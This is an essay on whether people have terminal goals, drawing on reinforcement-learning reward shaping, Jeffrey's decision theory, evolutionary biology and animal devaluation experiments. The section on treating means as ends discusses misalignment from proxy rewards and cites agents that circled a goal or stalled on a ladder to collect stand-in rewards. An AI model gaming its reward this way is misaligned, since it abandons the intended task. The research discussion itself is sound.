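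Rewards that belong to the step from one state to another pose a harder problem. If a canteen near the woman's home starts giving meals away, the eater goes straight there. If the earner's pleasure comes from being paid and food does nothing for her, she goes to work as before. But one can also extend the shaping formula to the new step from home to the canteen. A free meal is then worth 10 to the eater, 1 to the fidget and 10 to the earner, in each case 1 more than going to work, so all three go to the canteen. As Cao and colleagues note, rewards that differ by a potential produce the same best behaviour in every environment, so no further experiment of this sort would separate them.

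An earner of this kind has strange wants, however, because she gets nothing from a meal she has bought and 10 from the same meal when it is free. A more natural assumption is that the pleasure of a meal depends mainly on the meal. If so, changing her environment can show whether she wants food or money for its own sake. The assumption isn't always right, because people also enjoy progress and relief, which depend on where they were before. If two descriptions of a person predict the same choices in every possible environment, one could call them the same wants written in two ways, as Amin and Singh do with a change of units. Anyone who thinks the descriptions still really differ would need evidence other than her choices, such as measurements of her brain.

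The results also assume that the agent understands its situation and that its rewards stay the same when the situation changes. Both assumptions often fail for people. The man who never swims after lunch wrongly believes it is dangerous, but an observer who assumed he knew it was safe would conclude that he disliked swimming. Dewey's job applicant came to like stylish suits while working out what to wear, so a new environment meant to reveal a person's wants may instead create them.

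### Treating a means as an end

The eater and the earner behave alike because the earner's pleasure in being paid comes with a matching dislike of hoarding. Without such a match, a small reward for a means can change behaviour completely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 and a terminal goal worth a large amount M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for as long as it likes.

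Suppose a mountaineer wants the highest average reward per day. Each day at home, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the weather is good enough to set out. He then spends a miserable day in a tent halfway up, worth −1, reaches the summit the next day, worth 20, and goes home. He waits 100 days on average, so each round takes 102 days and brings a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, which is 19/102, or about 0.19 per day.

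Now suppose he follows a stand-in reward that is correct for home and the summit but gives the tent 1 instead of −1. By this measure, climbing to the summit whenever he can would bring him 21/102, or about 0.21, a day. Staying in the tent brings him 1 a day, so he never leaves it. His true average is then −1, the lowest possible. Any stand-in reward for the tent above about 0.198 would have the same effect.

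Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation, meaning that the stand-in reward mixes what a state yields with what it leads to. Let r be the true reward of a state. Let V be its value, which here means the expected total, from that state onward, of the amount by which rewards exceed the long-run average. A stand-in reward r̂ conflates them if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

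c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The degree of conflation is a number β between 0 and 1. If home has a value of 0, the tent has a value of about 18.6, because being there saves the mountaineer 100 days of waiting at 0.186 a day. The summit has a value of about 19.8. Giving the tent a stand-in reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 10 per cent, and about 6 per cent would be enough to trap him.

In their main theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a degree of 1 per cent, the proof uses an M above 90,000 and an ε below 1 in 300, though less extreme values may be enough. The theorem applies only to this three-state example. They expect similar problems wherever a very rewarding state is hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding one is easy to stay in, but leave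 a general proof to later work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

The trap is consistent with the shaping theorem. Without discounting, safe extra rewards must add up to zero around any loop (Brown University slides, 2024). If the mountaineer's potentials equal his values, he gains about 18.6 on reaching the tent and 1.2 on reaching the summit, loses 19.8 on going home, and gains nothing from another day in the tent. But he gets the stand-in reward again for every day he stays, so it doesn't add up to zero. In a study that Marklund and colleagues cite, a program learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for getting closer to its goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

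An observer can easily make this kind of mistake. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream, perhaps only for her health. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people consider only what they get immediately. If people also consider what comes later, and the method compares single steps from the same starting point, it treats value as reward. For the mountaineer, it would assign a reward of 18.6 to the tent and 19.8 to the summit. Something similar seems to have happened with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on learned rewards stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

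This is a difficulty for any version of the relational account that considers only how strongly a person is drawn to each goal. The mountaineer with correct rewards has strong reason to reach the tent, since its value is almost as high as the summit's. Yet he leaves the next morning, while the mountaineer with the stand-in reward stays for good. To predict this difference, we need to know how much of the tent's attraction comes from the summit and how much is its own. Underived priority plays this role in the choir example. Even a very small underived priority is then harder to dismiss as unimportant, because a small reward available every day may outweigh a large one available three or four times a year.

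However, whether the mountaineer in the example gets stuck depends on the size of the stand-in reward. Rewards of 0.1 and 1 for the tent are equally underived, but with a reward of 0.1 he still goes to the summit. People also tire of things. If the reward for the tent fell by half each day, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, he would stay for three days and then climb, because a fourth day would bring less than his average of about 0.21. A miser whose pleasure in money never fades is therefore more likely to get stuck than someone whose pleasure in being paid soon passes.

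### Desirability without a bottom layer

All these models begin with a list of states and a reward for each. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of decision that needs no such list. It applies to propositions, such as "my sister lives", and gives each one a desirability, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that it was true. A proposition can be true in various ways, and its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, then:

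desirability of "X or Y" = (P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

In Jeffrey's theory, the utilities of 1 for "she lives" and 0 for "she dies" in the penicillin example are the same kind of number as the 0.9 for giving her the drug. If she lives, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will be in full health, which has a desirability of 1.1, and a 20 per cent chance that she will have permanently weak lungs, which has a desirability of 0.6. The desirability of her living is the weighted average, 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. Her living in full health can be true in different ways too. The standard axioms, due to Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, assume that one can always divide a proposition further, so the theory has no bottom layer of outcomes from which all the other desirabilities come.

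In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that a rational agent need not have a utility function over complete physical descriptions of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, such a function would have to specify which arrangements of quarks are beautiful. In Jeffrey's theory, she can assign a desirability directly to the proposition "the garden is beautiful", whatever gardens are made of. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

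His main example is a button that is worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. If you haven't pressed it yet, no one can compute the utility of your history by inspecting it day by day, because you might still press it tomorrow. But you can estimate how good your prospects are. If you begin with a probability of 1/2 that you will never press it, 1/4 that you will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, your prospects are initially worth 0. They fall to −3.3 after one day without pressing it and −6 after two.

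A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that people's concepts don't come from physics but thought Jeffrey's theory only hinted at a solution. A full account would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how an agent revises their desirability as it learns. The reviewer also noted that the estimates aren't always easier to compute than the utilities. For example, if a randomly chosen computer program determines when you press the button, no method can calculate the probability that you ever will.

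For the question of terminal goals, the more important reply is that the averaging rule relates desirabilities to one another but doesn't create differences between them. If every proposition had the same desirability, whether 0 or 7, all the averages would come out right, but the person would have no reason to do anything. The differences come from the person's preferences, which Jeffrey treats as fundamental, according to Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. Jeffrey's theory therefore doesn't explain why anyone prefers one thing to another. It only allows preferences to be about propositions at any level of detail.

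Dividing a proposition into more specific ones is also different from finding a further purpose. A woman who wants to hear some music could hear a quartet or a song, and the song could be fast or slow. These divisions may never end, but she doesn't want music as a means to hearing a slow song. So if there is no bottom layer, there is no most specific thing that she wants, but she may or may not want music for its own sake.

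Jeffrey's theory can still express the difference between means and ends without a special category for either. The brother is equally glad to learn that his sister lived with penicillin and that she lived without it, so once he knows that she is alive, the penicillin adds nothing. But if he knows only that she had penicillin, he still cares whether she lived. A miser may give "I have a good pension" a desirability of 5 and "I have a good pension and a chest of gold" a desirability of 8, so the gold adds 3 even when his old age is secure. A defender of the relational account can use such comparisons to define a goal as terminal, relative to a list of other matters, if it still makes a difference to desirability once those matters are settled. The miser's gold would count as terminal if the list included his pension, but might not if the list also included his fear of his brother-in-law. Jeffrey's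 axioms always allow the list to be extended.

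## What evolutionary biology says about fixed and replaceable parts

The formal models take a set of wants as given and don't explain where they came from. Ngo addresses this by comparing goals to genes, and suggests that goals become fixed as other goals come to depend on them. Biologists have studied how this happens in organisms. Evolutionary theory also helps the case for terminal goals, because it explains why people might be born with wants that serve none of their other goals.

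### Why old parts persist

The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl used the word "burden" for the way an organism's features depend on one another in nested layers. A vertebrate's backbone, for example, carries its ribs and protects its spinal cord, so a change to the backbone is likely to disturb both. According to *Riedl's burden and the body plan* (2010), Riedl thought that tightly integrated features become "locked-in" and are harder for evolution to change than most biologists now think.

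The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a similar idea, which he calls generative entrenchment. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part to every part it directly affects. The more parts a given part affects, directly or indirectly, the more entrenched it is. In one of their networks, losing the connection from gene 16 to gene 13 does much more damage than losing the connection from gene 5 to gene 3, because the first leads on to five more genes in a row, with side branches, while the second leads no further.

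In the simplest models, the chance that a change will be an improvement falls exponentially as the number of dependent parts rises. If each dependent part has a 90 per cent chance of still working after the change, the chance that they all still work is 59 per cent with 5 parts, 12 per cent with 20, and about 0.5 per cent with 50.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by altering a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. He started with 100 networks of 20 genes and 20 connections. Mutations rewired the networks at random, and those that kept more of their original connections reproduced more. In Kauffman's version every original connection mattered equally, and about 45 per cent of them were gone after 1,000 generations. Wimsatt and Schank changed the simulation so that losing a connection reduced a network's reproduction more if more genes lay downstream of it. About half the connections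 still disappeared, but almost all of these had few genes downstream. The most entrenched connections, those with the most genes downstream, survived even when losing them reduced reproduction only slightly more than losing others.

This supports Ngo's main point, since a part can become almost permanent just because of its position. But the oldest or earliest part isn't always the most entrenched. Embryos of related animals often differ more at the very beginning of development than later, when the body plan takes shape. Galis (2023), in *Evolvability of body plans*, finds weak support for the idea that this later stage persists because embryos can absorb disturbances, and strong support for the rival idea that it persists because the genes active then affect many features at once. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, and Galis's earlier work links changes in that number to stillbirth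 and childhood cancer. By analogy, a goal someone adopts at twenty could be more entrenched than one she has had since age three, if she has built more of her life on it.

Entrenchment can also end. Some Mexican cavefish descend from sighted fish that entered dark caves, where eyes no longer helped them find food. Over many generations they went blind, although their embryos still begin to form eyes. This resembles a removal test, and it suggests a similar test for goals. If a goal persists only because other goals depend on it, it should weaken once those other goals are gone, though perhaps slowly. If it lasts indefinitely without them, entrenchment can't be the whole explanation.

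### Replacing essential genes

Ngo claims that even the most conserved genes could be replaced. Biologists can test this by supplying a substitute. Humans and baker's yeast diverged about a billion years ago, but more than 2,000 yeast genes, around 30 per cent of the yeast genome, still have human counterparts. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* describes the usual method. Researchers put the human version of an essential gene into yeast cells and delete the yeast version or switch it off. The cells die without a working version, so if colonies grow, the human gene must be performing the yeast gene's function.

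In an experiment published in *Science* in 2015, Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues tried to replace 414 essential yeast genes, one at a time, with their human counterparts, and succeeded with 47 per cent. The similarity of the human and yeast sequences only partly predicted which replacements would work, and the process a gene belonged to was a better predictor. Genes for making sterols, which are components of cell membranes, could usually be replaced, while genes that start DNA copying usually could not.

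So an essential gene can still be replaceable. Many of the human genes that failed in yeast probably did so because they didn't fit the other yeast genes they had to work with, as Ngo would expect. They can't simply be bad at their jobs, because they do the same jobs in people. If goals are similar, the best way to predict whether someone can replace a goal is to look at the group of goals it works with. A violinist might easily move to another orchestra but be unable to change her practice hours without disrupting her marriage, sleep and teaching.

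The experiment was a fairly easy test of replaceability, however, because each human gene was related to the yeast gene it replaced. In evolution, an unrelated gene has sometimes taken over, which is a harder exchange. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make most of its ATP, descend from bacteria. In most species, though, the bacterial enzyme that copied their genes into RNA has been replaced by one that resembles an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. A few single-celled organisms still have the bacterial version.

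Even the genes for making chlorophyll, which Ngo chose to illustrate genes that hardly change, include an example of replacement. One of the last steps in making chlorophyll originally depended on an enzyme that works in the dark. Later an unrelated enzyme evolved that does the same job but needs light. Pine trees have both, but flowering plants have lost the older one, so bean seedlings that sprout in the dark are pale yellow.

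The chlorophyll case also suggests how a central part can be replaced without disaster. The new enzyme was already working before flowering plants lost the old one, so they always had at least one. People can replace goals in the same way. A man whose friendships, routine and self-respect all depend on his job may be unable to imagine giving it up. But if he starts helping at a boatyard two days a week, he may find after five years that the boatyard supports all three. Losing the job overnight would make it seem much less replaceable than it is.

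However, a yeast cell with a working human gene shows no sign of grief over losing its own version, so these experiments have no equivalent of Kate's grief for her husband.

### Whether the analogy is about copies or roles

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection favours whatever gene variants get the most copies of themselves into later generations. Each variant therefore behaves as if its own copying were the goal. The genes in an organism usually cooperate, because they can reach the next generation only through the same eggs or sperm. One exception is a stretch of mouse DNA called the t haplotype. A male with one copy can pass it to more than 90 per cent of his offspring instead of half, although males with two copies die or are sterile. A follower of Dawkins could argue that Ngo has the analogy backwards, because if "terminal" means anything for genes,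 every gene variant is terminal and organisms are the means.

In the yeast experiment, when a human gene replaces a yeast gene, the cell grows much as before but no longer passes on the yeast variant. Ngo's claim that a gene is replaceable in principle is true of the gene's role in the cell, which the human gene can fill. But Dawkins's theory is about the copies of a gene that are passed on.

Ngo's argument only requires goals to have roles. Goals in one person's mind don't compete by leaving different numbers of offspring, so there is no reason to expect each goal to act as if its purpose were to copy itself. But some goals may depend on others, as some genes do, and Wimsatt's networks describe that kind of dependence whether or not genes are selfish.

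But the objection does weaken the analogy. A yeast cell doesn't want anything, so it can't want any of its genes for their own sake. Biologists therefore don't need a terminal category to explain why genes persist. People do want things, so an explanation of their goals that leaves out this category may be incomplete.

### Wants without a further purpose

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness itself. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. For example, a taste for sweet things led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which gave them energy. A woman with the same taste may now choose a diet cola, knowing that it provides almost no energy. She isn't making a mistake, because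 she wants the sweetness, not the energy. Similarly, people who use contraception still want sex, even though the desire evolved because it led to reproduction, which they are deliberately preventing.

Most people who use contraception never wanted sex only as a way of having descendants, so contraception isn't quite a removal test. Reproduction explains their desire as a cause rather than a further goal, just as nerves explain why Hume's runner hates pain. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, people probably inherit many wants of this kind, because their ancestors had to solve many different problems, such as finding food, keeping warm and choosing a mate. Besides the friendship and the choir in the earlier example, Anna would then have some wants with a priority that doesn't derive from other goals and that she never had to acquire.

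The theory may also explain why the parents in the hospital wouldn't exchange their day-old daughter for another healthy baby. Ancestors who didn't care which baby they took home would have left fewer descendants, though the parents don't have to know or care about this.

However, an adaptation doesn't always involve a want. People blink when something flies towards their eyes, without first wanting to protect them. An adaptation can also be a way of learning what to want, as when children come to like the food that people around them eat. So we can't count a person's terminal goals by counting her adaptations.

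### Which rewards a learner should inherit

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses computer simulations to study a simple version of the question of why natural selection didn't just make animals want descendants. Each simulated agent inherits a set of rewards and spends its life learning how to get them. The researchers separately measure its fitness, which stands for its success at reproducing. They then look for the inherited rewards that produce the highest average fitness across many environments.

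In one task, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains 1 unit of fitness each time it eats, and it is hungry again a step later. Water adds nothing to its fitness, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Water is therefore only a means to food. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of rewards, each over lives of 75,000 steps, and these were the best:

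| State of the agent | Inherited reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the most important difference is between −0.05 and −0.01, which in effect makes thirst unpleasant even when the agent has nothing to eat. Every set of rewards that outperformed the best food-only set penalized thirst. But the size of the penalty mattered, because some agents found it so rewarding not to be thirsty that they didn't eat often enough.

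Another task is closer to a removal test. An agent with two boxes can eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before it escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contain food for the remaining 10,000. The best of 54,000 sets of rewards penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents with these rewards learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they were ready when the food arrived, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

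In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a task in which a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until it reaches it, and after it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The bird plans its route, but its planning wrongly assumes that what it can sense at the moment is all it needs to know. They compared three birds over 10,000 steps:

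| What the bird finds rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 61 |
| Eating | 1 |
| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 409 |

The bird that cared only about eating usually got stuck, because it expected to find food where it had found it before. The most successful bird weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. Unlike the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues studied, which leave the best course of action unchanged, the novelty reward has to change what the bird does, because the bird would otherwise follow a bad plan.

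The benefit depends on how limited the learner is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its rewards were. One that could plan eight steps ahead could always reach the worm, so it needed no reward except eating. The extra reward for novelty helped most when the bird's planning ability was between these two levels. When the bird again couldn't see the worm, this reward made it about 65 per cent as successful as an agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

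Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about people from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Someone who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. People who lack that understanding leave more descendants if they value things such as food and sex directly.

These results support the case for terminal goals more than they support Ngo's view. They suggest that a creature with limited foresight will do better if it inherits several wants, even when some of the things it wants are only means to reproduction. The agent's dislike of thirst doesn't depend on working out that thirst prevents it from eating, so in the terms of the choir example, its wish for water has underived priority.

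Singh and colleagues say that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is one of degree, by which they mean how directly an activity contributes to reproduction. Sex, for example, contributes more directly than childhood play. A child can still want to play entirely for the sake of playing. Their view therefore doesn't support the relational account, because Ngo's claim is about how a person's desires relate to each other now, not about the history of those desires.

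A defender of the relational account has a better reply, which is that Singh and colleagues built the distinction between reward and value into their agents from the start. Each agent had inherited rewards that stayed fixed for life and separate estimates of what each action would lead to. The simulations show which rewards such a learner should have, but they can't show that people learn this way, or that an inherited want can't fade or gain support from other goals.

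### Why animals have preferences at all

An animal could have inherited drives without having preferences in the human sense. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that beliefs evolved partly because the outside world can be misleading. A predator may be camouflaged, so an animal does better if it combines several clues and can use what it learns in more than one way. Sterelny doubts the same argument explains preferences. The parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving one another, so signals such as thirst can be simple and reliable. On this view, an animal can manage well with separate drives, each responding to its own signal.

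David Spurrett disagrees in *The Descent of Preferences* (2021). He argues that an animal with many possible actions has to use its body efficiently, and that representing how valuable each action would be in its present circumstances helps it do so. A tired, thirsty deer that notices a wolf near the stream can't rest, drink and run away at once. If it can compare the value of these actions, it doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of tiredness, thirst and wolves.

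Spurrett's account fits the relational view in one respect, because the deer has to know how good drinking would be now but not whether drinking is an end or a means. However, the values still need a source, as the priorities in Anna's equations did.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for a mechanism that rejects a harmful action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution has added many such mechanisms, and the later ones tend to be more abstract and respond to more distant consequences. According to Heylighen, these mechanisms deal with different problems and never combine their results on a single scale, as a utility function would. In humans, conscious reflection works more like a discussion between them.

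One of his reasons is that real decisions involve too many interacting considerations for any physical system to calculate a complete utility function. That is a good reason to doubt that people have one in their heads, but their choices could still fit one, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without calculating it. A stable circle of preferences would be better evidence that their choices don't fit one. Suppose a man would give up an hour's sleep for a good meal, the meal for an evening with friends, and the evening for the hour's sleep. If he kept choosing this way when nothing else had changed, no single scale could describe all three choices.

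However, Heylighen's theory doesn't rule out terminal goals, since a person without one overall utility function can still want several things for their own sakes. It also leaves open how the later mechanisms depend on the earlier ones. In his example, someone sees a thorny bush, imagines the pain of stepping into it and walks around it. She may be avoiding the thorns only because they would hurt, or she may also want to keep her skin intact. If she avoided the bush just as carefully after losing the ability to feel pain, avoiding pain couldn't be her only reason.

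## Experiments on animals and brains: removing the reward

Evolutionary theory gives reasons to expect animals to inherit some wants, but it doesn't show which things they pursue as ends. A rat can't explain why it presses a lever for food, but an experimenter can spoil the food and see whether the rat stops pressing. This procedure, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, is the laboratory form of the removal test.

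### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. They then gave the rats injections that cause nausea, pairing them with the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer produced any food. Those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than the others.

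Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No food came during the test, so a rat couldn't learn directly that pressing the lever now led to something nasty. To press less, it had to combine two things it already knew, that the lever produced this food and that the food was no longer any good. The driver in the chocolate example did much the same when he heard about the earthquake and put back his keys.

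The experiment shows that the rats pressed the lever as a means to food, but not that they wanted food for its own sake. A test of that would remove the benefit of eating and leave the taste. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) mentions two old findings of this sort. Hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which doesn't nourish them, and animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Their interest in eating therefore doesn't depend entirely on getting nourishment, although a rat presumably has no beliefs about nourishment that it could give up.

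### Habits

In 1982 Adams varied how long rats were trained to press a lever for food pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets were paired with illness. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. By the removal test alone, lever pressing might seem to have become a terminal goal for the rats that had earned 500 pellets.

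The usual explanation is that pressing the lever had become a habit. After enough practice, the sight of the lever triggers the press, and what the press will produce no longer matters. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had earlier received amphetamine, a drug that makes habits form sooner. After their food had been paired with nausea, they kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less often. They were less inclined to collect the pellets, so they hadn't come to want them regardless of the nausea.

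Perhaps the rats had come to want to press the lever. If so, they should be disposed to do whatever they expect will let them press it, such as learning a new route through a maze to reach it. If the sight of the lever only triggered a habit, they would have no reason to look for it. This distinction matters for Ngo's claim that strategies crystallise into goals, because a strategy can also become a routine without becoming a goal, as when someone transfers money to his savings every month out of habit but doesn't want money for its own sake.

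Habits of this kind have proved hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to find a similar effect of training, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

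| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Electrodes disconnected from one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials | 48 or 96 trials | One earpiece removed |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials | 160 trials | Some coins now cost points |
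| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until unwanted |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until unwanted |

In all five experiments, people worked less for outcomes that had lost their value than for those still worth having. In the first, they responded 74 percentage points less often to the signal for the disconnected wrist, but only 2 points less often to the other signal. Longer training didn't reliably weaken this effect in any experiment. In New York, pressing for the unwanted snack fell by 0.24 presses a second after one day's training and by 0.40 after three days'. If a habit were forming, one would expect a smaller drop after longer training, though the two groups didn't differ reliably.

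De Wit and colleagues warn against concluding too much from failures. In every experiment, people still responded to some extent for rewards that had lost their value, especially in the two with snacks, and this could be a sign of habit. Three days of training may also be too short. They cite a diary study in which everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, and a field experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports the one success since, in which people used a phone app in daily life and longer training made them less sensitive to the loss of the reward. However, the most engaged users were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had practised more. The other standard test for habits changes the rules so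 that responding prevents the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test didn't reveal habits in people either.

Rats don't always form habits with practice. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever that delivered food only while a tone was playing. After as many as 66 sessions, spoiling the food still made the rats press less. So repeating an action doesn't by itself make it independent of its goal. This fits the case of the van driver who resigned after thirty years on the same round. When someone keeps working after she no longer needs the pay, habit is therefore only one possible explanation, and it needs its own evidence.

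### Hunger and salt

Hunger alone doesn't always make an animal work harder for food, though it should if the animal had a fixed list of ends such as "eat when hungry". Bernard Balleine found this in 1992 when he trained rats to press a lever for pellets while they weren't hungry, and then restricted their food. They pressed more only if they had previously eaten those pellets while hungry. Similarly, rats trained while hungry and then given plenty to eat slowed down only if they had already tried the pellets on a full stomach.

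Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. The animal has to taste a food to find out how good it is in the animal's present state, and its seeking changes only after that. The same may be true of people. Someone who was violently sick after eating melon might walk to the market for another the next day and discover at the first bite that she can't bear it.

These results make it hard to put particular foods on a list of innate goals. How a pellet tastes to a hungry rat may be largely innate, but the rat learns to want pellets by tasting them. A defender of terminal goals can shorten the list to things like pleasant tastes. This is close to Dewey's view that people begin with impulses and acquire desires as they discover what satisfies them.

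Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge got a very different result in 2013. They taught rats that one lever sliding into the cage meant a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and that another meant a squirt of salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. The rats approached the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. This state was new to the rats, since laboratory animals almost never run short of salt, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes. When the salt lever next appeared, this time without the salt solution, the rats approached it at once and sniffed and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever.

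These rats had never tasted salt while they needed it, so they had no opportunity for incentive learning. They may have differed from Balleine's rats partly because approaching a signal requires less knowledge than performing an action to get something. But this can't be the whole explanation, since *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats also change how much they work for salt without any previous experience of lacking it. Salt may be a special case. The brain's response to salt also changes with need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons normally fell below its resting level when the rats tasted salt, but after sodium depletion it rose higher than it had for sugar.

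An entry reading "avoid very salty things" would have had to disappear from the rats' list of ends overnight. But something more basic may have stayed the same. In a theory that Juechems and Summerfield discuss, an animal has setpoints for such things as water and warmth, and reward is the amount by which an action brings it closer to them. Suppose that a rat's setpoint for sodium is 10 units and that a mouthful of salt adds 2:

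- with normal sodium, the rat goes from 10 to 12, so its distance from the setpoint grows from 0 to 2 and the reward is −2
- with depleted sodium, it goes from 5 to 7, so the distance shrinks from 5 to 3 and the reward is +2

The same target makes salt punishing on one day and rewarding on the next.

The rat pursues the salt, or the lever that signals it. It has no idea of sodium, so it would be odd to say that it wants its sodium level to be 10. The setpoint is more like the nerves that make Hume's runner hate pain. The pursuit of salt has underived priority, in the terms of the choir example, because its priority doesn't come from anything else the rat was already pursuing. That priority appeared as soon as the rat's body changed. Someone who knew about the machinery for regulating sodium could have predicted this, but someone who knew only how the rat's goals affected one another and how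 replaceable each was would not have. So for bodily needs, the relational account is missing something that improves prediction. Whether that also holds for friendship or a career depends on whether similar machinery supports them.

### Schroeder's theory

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder based his theory of desire on the brain's reward system, and in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) he and Nomy Arpaly applied it to moral motivation. On their view, to desire something intrinsically is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. This means that perceiving or thinking that the thing has come about contributes directly to a signal that drives a particular kind of learning. For example, when a mother sees that her son has recovered, the signal strengthens the tendencies that led up to that moment. She also wants the medicine, but on their view only because she believes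 it will help him.

This theory is the strongest scientific case for a separate kind of goal, because it locates the difference in the reward system rather than in the relations between goals. Two women might take equal trouble over the same thing even though only one woman's reward system treats it as a reward. The theory also covers wants that never lead to action. Nothing Kate does can show how much she wants her late husband back, but her reward system would presumably respond if she heard a key in the door and for a second thought it was him.

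Arpaly and Schroeder also distinguish desires from habits. *The Addict in Us all* cites their observation that a bad habit, such as going to places where drugs are available, can decide the outcome when an addict is struggling for self-control. She can have this habit without wanting to be in those places.

If the theory is right, terminal goals are a natural category that neuroscientists could investigate much as they investigate memory. But the theory depends on the brain having a reward signal of the right sort, and most of the evidence for such a signal concerns dopamine.

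### What dopamine signals

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made them fire in a burst. After a light had regularly preceded the juice, the burst came at the light, and the juice produced none. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fell quiet at the moment when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this matches the prediction error in reinforcement learning:

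error = reward now + γ × value of the new state − value of the previous state

If the juice is worth 1 and γ is set to 1 to ignore the short delay, the first drop produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the error is 1 at the light, 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives, and 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't. Later experiments showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would normally have ignored because it added no new information.

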